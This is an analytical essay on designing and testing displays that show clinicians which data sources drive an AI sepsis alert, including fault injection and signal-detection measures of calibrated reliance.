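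Detail can also persuade people without informing them. A table with a number for every input looks carefully reasoned, even when one of the inputs comes from a loose electrode. This may be why explanations made Kim and colleagues' participants rely more on both right and wrong answers. An influence figure is especially easy to misread as an endorsement. "Respiratory rate: +31" means the reading raised the score by 31 points, but a tired nurse may take it as strong evidence of sepsis.

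The order in which information is shown can add to this effect. Sokol and colleagues name two common errors in diagnosis: anchoring, or sticking to a first impression, and premature closure, or reaching a conclusion before considering the necessary evidence. Showing a score first encourages both. A targeting officer with two days could look at the sources and record a judgement before seeing the system's recommendation, as the participants did in the Mars experiment. Someone responding to an alarm can't do this, because the ringing phone has already revealed the system's conclusion.

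Then there is alarm fatigue, the tendency to stop responding to warnings when most of them turn out not to matter. Suppose a system has 66 inputs, as many as the features in Epic's second sepsis model, and each one is out of date or doubtful 2% of the time. If these problems arise independently, the share of alerts with at least one doubtful input is:

1 − 0.98⁶⁶ ≈ 74%

Staff soon stop noticing a caution that appears on three-quarters of alerts, as may have happened with the age alerts before the Minab strike. If the decision depends on the doubtful input in only one in 20 of those alerts, showing the caution only in those cases would reduce it to about 4% of all alerts, and staff might still read it.

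Many displays give operators numbers without suggesting any action. A nurse who learns that temperature added 3 points can't act on that. Eleven of the clinicians in Sivaraman and colleagues' study said they would next examine the patient, for example by raising the legs to see whether blood pressure improved, or by using ultrasound. They trusted such checks more than any of the AI's data. A source display could therefore name the one reading most worth checking at the bedside.

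### Doctors' fear of the record

Even a nurse or doctor who understands the display may worry about legal liability. Mansi and Riedl (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems*, interviewed ten physicians about a hypothetical system that recommended drug doses with explanations. All ten worried that doctors would rely on the AI without thinking critically, which could count as negligence. Most said they would disregard its recommendation completely if it differed from their own judgment, because following it might expose them to more liability. This would prevent the system from correcting their mistakes.

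The doctors usually protect themselves by following guidelines, consulting specialists and recording that they have done so. Several were unsure how this would work with AI. One wondered what would happen in a lawsuit if the system had recorded each time the doctor accepted or rejected its advice, and said, "I'm a little concerned about how this data would be used." These are the beliefs of a few doctors, many still in training, and a court might decide differently. Their beliefs can affect patient care even if they are wrong about the law, since Mansi and Riedl note that doctors who fear lawsuits order extra tests and refer more patients to specialists.

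A source display makes this problem worse because it leaves evidence of what the operator knew. If a nurse withholds treatment after reading that a warning depends on an old result, and the patient later dies, the log will show that she read it. If she treats the patient anyway, the log will show that she acted on doubtful data. She may decide it is safest to follow the protocol every time and ignore the display.

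The hospital can reduce the pressure to do this by writing down in advance what counts as a reasonable response to each message, who may read the log and for what purpose. Because it can't promise that a court will never see the log, the log should also record exactly what the screen showed and when, so that nobody later blames the nurse for missing information she never had. A message that leads to a quick test is easier to defend than one that invites her to dismiss the alarm, and here the habit of ordering extra tests would make the display more effective.

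### Two screens for one warning

At 03:00 the ward alarm rings about a 72-year-old woman with pneumonia. Her score is 48. Her only lactate result, 3.4 mmol/L, is from a sample taken at 18:00, nine hours earlier, and she has had intravenous fluids since then. One version of the nurse's screen shows the Shapley value of every input, with invented figures:

| Input | Reading | Points |
|---|---|---|
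| Heart rate | 112 | +9 |
| Lactate | 3.4 | +7 |
| Nursing notes | "Drowsy, flushed" | +5 |
| Respiratory rate | 21 | +3 |
| Temperature | 38.2 °C | +3 |
| White cell count | 12.9 | +2 |
| Blood pressure | 104/60 | +2 |
| Oxygen level | 97% | −1 |
| Starting score | | 18 |
| Total | | 48 |

The other version has one line and a button:

> Score 48. This warning disappears without the lactate result from 18:00, which is 9 hours old. **Send a new lactate first**

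Every figure in the table is correct, but a nurse who uses it to judge the old result will probably get the wrong answer. Taking 7 from 48 leaves 41, so the phone would apparently have rung without the lactate. In fact the score would have been 36. Lactate adds 2 points by itself, but a high lactate together with a fast heart rate adds another 10, and the Shapley method gives half of those to each. Removing the lactate loses all 10:

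48 − 2 − 10 = 36

The table also leaves out the age of the result. Adding a column of ages would fix that, but the nurse would still have to find the old result among eight rows, guess whether it mattered and decide what to do. The single line spares her these steps. It leaves out the heart rate, even though removing that reading would also silence the alarm, because the reading is only a minute old and nothing suggests a fault. In Cancro and colleagues' terms, the table shows influence, while the line is closer to sensitivity, meaning how an input would have to differ to change the output.

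The protocol already requires a lactate test, so the line mainly changes what the nurse does first and what she tells the doctor. She can send the blood at once, get a new result in about 25 minutes, and mention on the phone that the score depends on an old one. The doctor can then decide whether the woman is ill enough to start antibiotics before the new result arrives.

Nurses could misread "This warning disappears" as permission to go back to the other patients. A score of 36 means only that the model doesn't have enough evidence for an alarm without the woman's lactate, not that she is well. Her lactate may have risen to 5 since the evening, so the alarm should stay on until the new result arrives. A hospital might prefer to write "We need a new lactate to confirm this warning", which is safer but hides how much depends on the result. Nurses may respond differently to the two versions.

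The full table has one real advantage, which is that it can help operators catch a bad reading the system hasn't flagged. The monitor of the man with the loose electrode had logged no error, so a system that shows only sources flagged as doubtful would have shown nothing under his score of 62. A nurse used to seeing a warning there when something was wrong might have trusted the score more without one. A full table would have listed the respiratory rate of 32 near the top, and she could have compared it with the man's actual breathing.

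The short screen can borrow this advantage. When no influential source is known to be doubtful, it can name the reading that matters most and that the nurse can check in a minute:

> Score 62. If his breathing rate were normal, it would be 31. The monitor reads 32. **Enter a counted rate**

Every alert now has a line, which brings back some of the risk of alarm fatigue. But the line is about this patient, the nurse can check it by looking at him, and it never contains more than one reading and one action. The doctor can tap to open the full table, and anyone who investigates the case later can find it in the log.

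The single line can miss a pair of doubtful sources when either one can substitute for the other, as with the two gas detectors. If a lactate result and a nursing note are both old, the system should also test the alarm with both removed, and name both if the alarm depends on the pair.

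## Testing whether operators' reliance is calibrated

A hospital has to test a message such as "This warning disappears without the lactate result" to find out how nurses respond to it. But if it starts with a trial involving nurses, it won't be able to tell from a poor result whether the influence figure was false, the display missed the fault, or the nurses saw the message and ignored it. It is cheaper to check the software for the first two problems before involving nurses.

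### Breaking sources on purpose

Testers should start by comparing the influence figures with real ablations. Suppose the display shows that a score of 48 would be 36 without the lactate result. Testers disconnect the laboratory feed in a copy of the system, run the same patient's other data through it and compare the scores. After repeating this with several hundred old records, they know the display's typical error and how often it is wrong about whether the phone would ring. Disconnecting the feed is a tougher test than deleting one value, because a copy of the result may remain elsewhere, such as in the nursing notes.

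The next step is fault injection, which *A Survey on Failure Analysis and Fault Injection in AI Systems* (2024) describes as deliberately introducing faults into a system to observe its behaviour and check that it tolerates them. In *FaultGene* (2026), researchers delay the time stamps on a self-driving system's sensor data, treat long delays as lost frames, and alter the sensors' recorded positions to imitate misalignment. For the ward alarm, testers would corrupt, delay or remove one source at a time.

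| Fault | What testers do | What the display should show |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupted | Change a respiratory rate from 18 to 32, with no error flag | The rate as the reading to check, and the score if it were normal |
| Delayed | Hold back a new lactate result, so that the model keeps using one from nine hours ago | The result's age, and whether the alarm depends on it |
| Removed | Rename the lactate test, so that the model no longer recognises it | Lactate as expected but not received |

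Testers need their own list of the faults they injected. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026), which injects faults into AI agents, keeps such a list as a separate record. With this list, testers can count the faults the display showed, the faults it missed, and the warnings it gave on records they had not altered. They should also inject faults into two sources at once.

The nurses take part only after that. The hospital randomly assigns them to the old or new screen and gives them the ten minutes they would have in practice, with other patients to look after and phone interruptions. The order of cases also matters. *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking* used 24 cases in three blocks of eight, each with six correct AI recommendations and two incorrect ones in random order. The researchers made the incorrect recommendations plausible and didn't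 tell participants how many there were. A hospital should also include faults that don't affect the right decision, or nurses may learn to reject the AI's recommendation whenever they see a caution.

When a nurse misses a fault, testers need to know why. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) distinguishes whether the relevant cues are accessible, observable and timely from whether people can detect them. A nurse who never saw the message needs a better screen, while one who read it and carried on may need more time, more training or a more convincing message.

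### Better judgement or more suspicion

In this invented example, each group of nurses handles 160 outputs based on sound data and 40 based on a corrupted source. In the corrupted cases, the fault would lead to the wrong action. Nurses accept an output by acting on it as it stands and reject it by checking or correcting it first.

| | Without the display | With the display |
|---|---|---|
| Sound outputs accepted | 150 of 160 (94%) | 144 of 160 (90%) |
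| Corrupted outputs accepted | 30 of 40 (75%) | 12 of 40 (30%) |
| Correct decisions | 160 of 200 (80%) | 172 of 200 (86%) |

The display prevents 18 wrong acceptances at the cost of 6 wrong rejections. But nurses who had merely become more suspicious would also reject more outputs of both kinds. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals, separates the ability to tell cases apart (sensitivity, d′) from the general tendency to accept or reject (bias, c):

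d′ = z(share of sound outputs accepted) − z(share of corrupted outputs accepted)

c = −½ × [z(share of sound outputs accepted) + z(share of corrupted outputs accepted)]

The function z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Without the display, d′ is 1.53 − 0.67 = 0.86 and c is −1.10. With it, d′ is 1.81 and c is −0.38. A negative c means a tendency to accept, a convention *Beyond AI advice* (2026) also uses. The nurses therefore became less inclined to accept outputs, but also much better at telling sound ones from corrupted ones. If they had only become more suspicious and caught the same 28 corrupted outputs, they would have wrongly rejected about 59 sound ones instead of 16.

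Neither number shows whether the system changed anyone's mind. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) proposes two measures that do. For both, people decide once before seeing the advice and again afterwards.

- Relative AI reliance: of the cases where the person started wrong and the advice was right, the share in which the person switched to the advice.
- Relative self-reliance: of the cases where the person started right and the advice was wrong, the share in which the person kept the original decision.

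In their experiment, 200 people recruited online judged whether hotel reviews were fake. Highlighting the words that had influenced the AI raised relative AI reliance from 29.6% to 38.9%, a difference of borderline statistical significance, while relative self-reliance stayed at about 70%. The highlighting seemed to help people accept good advice but had no clear effect on how well they resisted bad advice.

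Both measures leave out cases in which the person and the AI agreed from the start, because nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI. This omission is important for a source display. The table divides the nurses' decisions, assuming that nurses who first agreed with a sound output always stuck to it.

| First decision | Cases | Right in the end without the display | Right in the end with the display |
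|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, and the output was sound | 50 | 40 (80%) | 34 (68%) |
| Right, and the output was corrupted | 25 | 10 (40%) | 21 (84%) |
| Wrong, and the corrupted output agreed | 15 | 0 | 7 |

The first row gives relative AI reliance and the second gives relative self-reliance. The third row fits neither measure but contains 7 of the 18 errors that the display prevented, so a tester should report it separately. In those 7 cases, the nurses first made the same mistake as the system, then corrected it when they saw that a source was faulty. The method also requires a first decision, which nurses can't make once the phone is ringing, so it suits rehearsed cases better than a realistic simulation of an alarm.

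### What accuracy and trust ratings conceal

A hospital might prefer to report only that correct decisions rose from 80% to 86%. A recent experiment that displayed sources separately shows the danger of reporting only that figure. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people whether used cars were reasonably priced. An AI advised them using photographs and technical specifications, and its advice was right 75% of the time. Some people saw only the overall advice, while others also saw separate assessments based on the photographs and on the specifications, with explanations.

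People with the fullest display made correct decisions 66.9% of the time, compared with 61.8% for those who saw only the overall advice. But they overrode wrong advice less often (35.4% of cases, compared with 43.8%). They did better mainly because they agreed with the AI more, and the AI was usually right. On these figures, their ability to tell right advice from wrong (d′) barely changed, from 0.31 to 0.38, while their bias toward accepting advice grew, with c moving from −0.31 to −0.56. Accepting every recommendation would have produced correct decisions 75% of the time, more than either group achieved.

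The drop in overriding between those two groups could be due to chance. When Mishra and colleagues combined all the groups that saw separate assessments, overriding fell from 41.9% to 35.8%, a statistically significant drop. The separate assessments influenced people only when the assessments agreed with each other, even though the researchers had chosen the cars so that agreement was unrelated to whether the AI was right. The participants weren't car professionals, and their decisions weren't life-critical. Still, a hospital that shows nurses two agreeing sources should check that it isn't just making them more likely to accept the AI's advice, whether or not the advice is right.

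*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) raises the problem that two displays can produce equal accuracy while one makes operators too accepting of the AI's advice and the other makes them too suspicious of it. In a hospital, these two errors harm different patients.

Stated trust is an even weaker guide. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's ratings of their own reliance explained only about 18% of the variation in how often they followed the AI's advice. In the hotel-review experiment, highlighting changed behaviour, but average trust was almost the same with it (4.40 out of 7) as without it (4.45). Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 studies in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* and concluded that trust and confidence ratings don't necessarily reveal whether people rely on AI appropriately. Ratings are still worth collecting, because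 a nurse who hates a display may stop using it.

### When faults are rare

In the worked example, 20% of the outputs were corrupted. Testers need that many to learn anything in an afternoon, but suppose that only 2% of outputs on the ward are corrupted. If nurses accept and reject at the same rates as in the test, 1,000 real cases would give these results:

| | Without the display | With the display | Change |
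|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted outputs accepted (of 20) | 15 | 6 | 9 fewer |
| Sound outputs rejected (of 980) | 61 | 98 | 37 more |
| Correct decisions | 92.4% | 89.6% | 2.8 points lower |

The display raised accuracy in the test but lowers it on the ward. It is worth having there only if a wrong acceptance does at least about four times as much harm as a wrong rejection (37 ÷ 9 ≈ 4.1). If the two were equally harmful, the display would be worth having only if more than about 7.7% of outputs were corrupted.

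The four-times threshold is easy to meet if rejecting an output means counting a patient's breaths for a minute, because 37 minutes of work would prevent 9 errors. It is harder to meet if rejection means that a patient with sepsis waits an hour for antibiotics. Designers can therefore improve the balance, without making nurses any better at spotting faults, by making a quick check the easiest response to a doubtful source.

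The calculation has a weakness, which is that nurses may not behave the same way when faults are rare. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) uses a standard result from signal detection theory: the best threshold for responding depends on how common the signal is and on the costs of each error. In this case:

evidence needed to reject = (sound outputs ÷ corrupted outputs) × (harm of a wrong rejection ÷ harm of a wrong acceptance)

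If both errors are equally harmful, a nurse should reject an output in the test when the likelihood ratio in favor of a fault is above 4 to 1, but on the ward only when it is above 49 to 1. With the display, nurses who adjust to the ward will reject fewer correct outputs than in the test, but they will also catch fewer faults. A hospital could check this with a second, smaller test in which each nurse sees one fault in a long simulated shift.

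### How many nurses

Suppose nurses without the display detect 60% of faults, and the hospital wants to know whether the display raises this to 80%. The usual standard is an 80% chance of finding a real difference of that size (the power) and a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none. If each nurse sees one faulty case, the number needed in each group is:

n = [1.96 × √(2p(1 − p)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

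Here p₁ is 0.6, p₂ is 0.8, and p is their average, 0.7. The test needs about 82 nurses per group, or 164 in all. Detecting a rise from 60% to only 70% would take about 356 per group.

Testing each nurse on several faults reduces the number of nurses needed, but not in proportion, because a careful nurse tends to be careful every time. If the correlation between results from the same nurse is 0.2, a study with four faults per nurse would need about 33 nurses per group. Mishra and colleagues had 60 people per group and 16 cases per person, but even after combining groups, they could reliably detect only accuracy differences of about 3.7 percentage points or more.

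A test large enough to measure the benefit may be too small to measure any rise in wrong rejections. In the worked example, wrong rejections rose from 10 to 16 out of 160, or by 3.75 percentage points. Even if each case came from a different nurse, the 95% confidence interval would run from a fall of 2 points to a rise of nearly 10. On a ward where 98% of outputs are sound, that range means anywhere from 22 fewer to 95 more wrong rejections per 1,000 cases. Measuring a 3.75-point rise properly would take more than 800 sound cases per group. Sound cases are easier to obtain than faulty ones because the hospital can collect them during ordinary shifts, provided that someone later establishes which outputs were sound.

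### What testers can borrow from

Few published trials appear to corrupt a data source and then measure operators' decisions. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar trial. It placed 38 intensive-care physicians in a simulated ward with a patient mannequin, a monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Each physician chose drug doses for six sepsis patients before and after seeing what they believed were an AI's recommendations. Two of the recommendations were deliberately unsafe.

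The physicians would have stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones, which gives a d′ of about 1.5 and a slight tendency to reject. They looked more at unsafe recommendations than at safe ones, but they didn't look more at the chart or the monitor when a recommendation was unsafe. They seem to have recognised a bad dose without checking the data again. That can work when the dose is extreme, as it was here, but a score of 62 looks the same whether or not a loose electrode caused it. The physicians also had no time limit, and the researchers had falsified the recommendation, not a data source.

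Plausible errors can be much harder to catch than absurd ones. *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. A hospital that tests its display only with absurd errors, or only on senior staff, will probably overestimate how well its staff catch errors.

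Many other experiments use participants unlike the operators of a life-critical system. In 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the participants were novices. They also found little agreement on which measures to use, so results are hard to compare.

A US Department of Defense manual (DoD, 2024) on the operational testing of AI-enabled systems calls for test data the developers have never seen, which may include erroneous inputs. Testers must also evaluate whether users can recognise and react to unexpected behaviour. These provisions could support the kind of test described here, although the manual doesn't apply to generative AI. DoD's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), a guidebook for tests during development, names calibrated trust as a critical area for testing.

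DoD's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) describes the department's measures of how people and autonomous systems work together as "not yet comprehensive or mature". *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems* (Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues) reports that the department started a centre in 2023 to measure calibrated trust, and that an Army laboratory was assigned to develop test standards for AI-enabled weapons. Because there is no accepted test to cite yet, a buyer has to write the faults, measures and pass marks into the contract.

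### Monitoring after release

No test can include every fault, and the system will change after the hospital installs it, so investigators need logs that let them replay a decision. Feeding the recorded data into the stored version of the model should produce the same score. Each log must keep every input as it stood at the time of the decision, even if someone later corrects the patient's record. It must also include the model version, any values the software filled in, what the nurse saw and what she did. The EU's general logging duty doesn't specify these details, so the contract should. Staff can check the logs by replaying 50 alerts a month. For a language model, the logs should also include the retrieved passages and settings, and staff should replay each answer several times.

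The hospital should also track how much each source influences scores over time. Suppose that removing lactate changes patients' scores by 6 points on average, and that this average varies from week to week with a standard deviation of 0.5. Then the laboratory renames the test, the model stops recognising it, and the average falls to 1. No individual nurse could see this drop of ten standard deviations, but an automatic check would catch it within a week. Some changes have a good reason, such as an influenza outbreak, which might make temperature more influential. DoD asks testers to enable timely detection of drift in the data, and requires test plans to identify measures that need re-evaluation after changes such as new sensors or data feeds.

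If one ward excludes the respiratory rate in 4% of alerts and another in 0.4%, the first may have worse electrodes, or its nurses may be excluding readings to silence alarms. Staff can find out by comparing a sample of the excluded readings with manual breath counts. A rate of zero is also suspicious. If 2% of readings are faulty, 1,000 alerts should include about 20 faulty readings, so staff who exclude none are probably not checking them.

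A near miss is an error that someone catches before it causes harm. For example, a nurse might notice that a patient with a recorded breathing rate of 32 is breathing normally. The error won't show up in patient outcomes, so the hospital depends on the nurse to report it. A button beside the reading could let her send the source, time and displayed value with one tap. The report has to reach whoever maintains that source, which didn't happen with the analyst's remarks about the Minab school. Testers can also use each confirmed near miss as a realistic fault to inject in their next test.

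Near-miss reports can't show how common faults are, because nobody reports the ones they miss. Staff have to check readings at random to estimate the fault rate. If they count the breaths of 300 patients and find 6 faulty readings, the best estimate is 2%, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 0.7% to 4.3%. Across that range, the display in the worked example breaks even at harm ratios from about 2 to more than 11. The hospital may therefore have to keep checking for months after installation before it can tell whether the display is worth its extra rejections.
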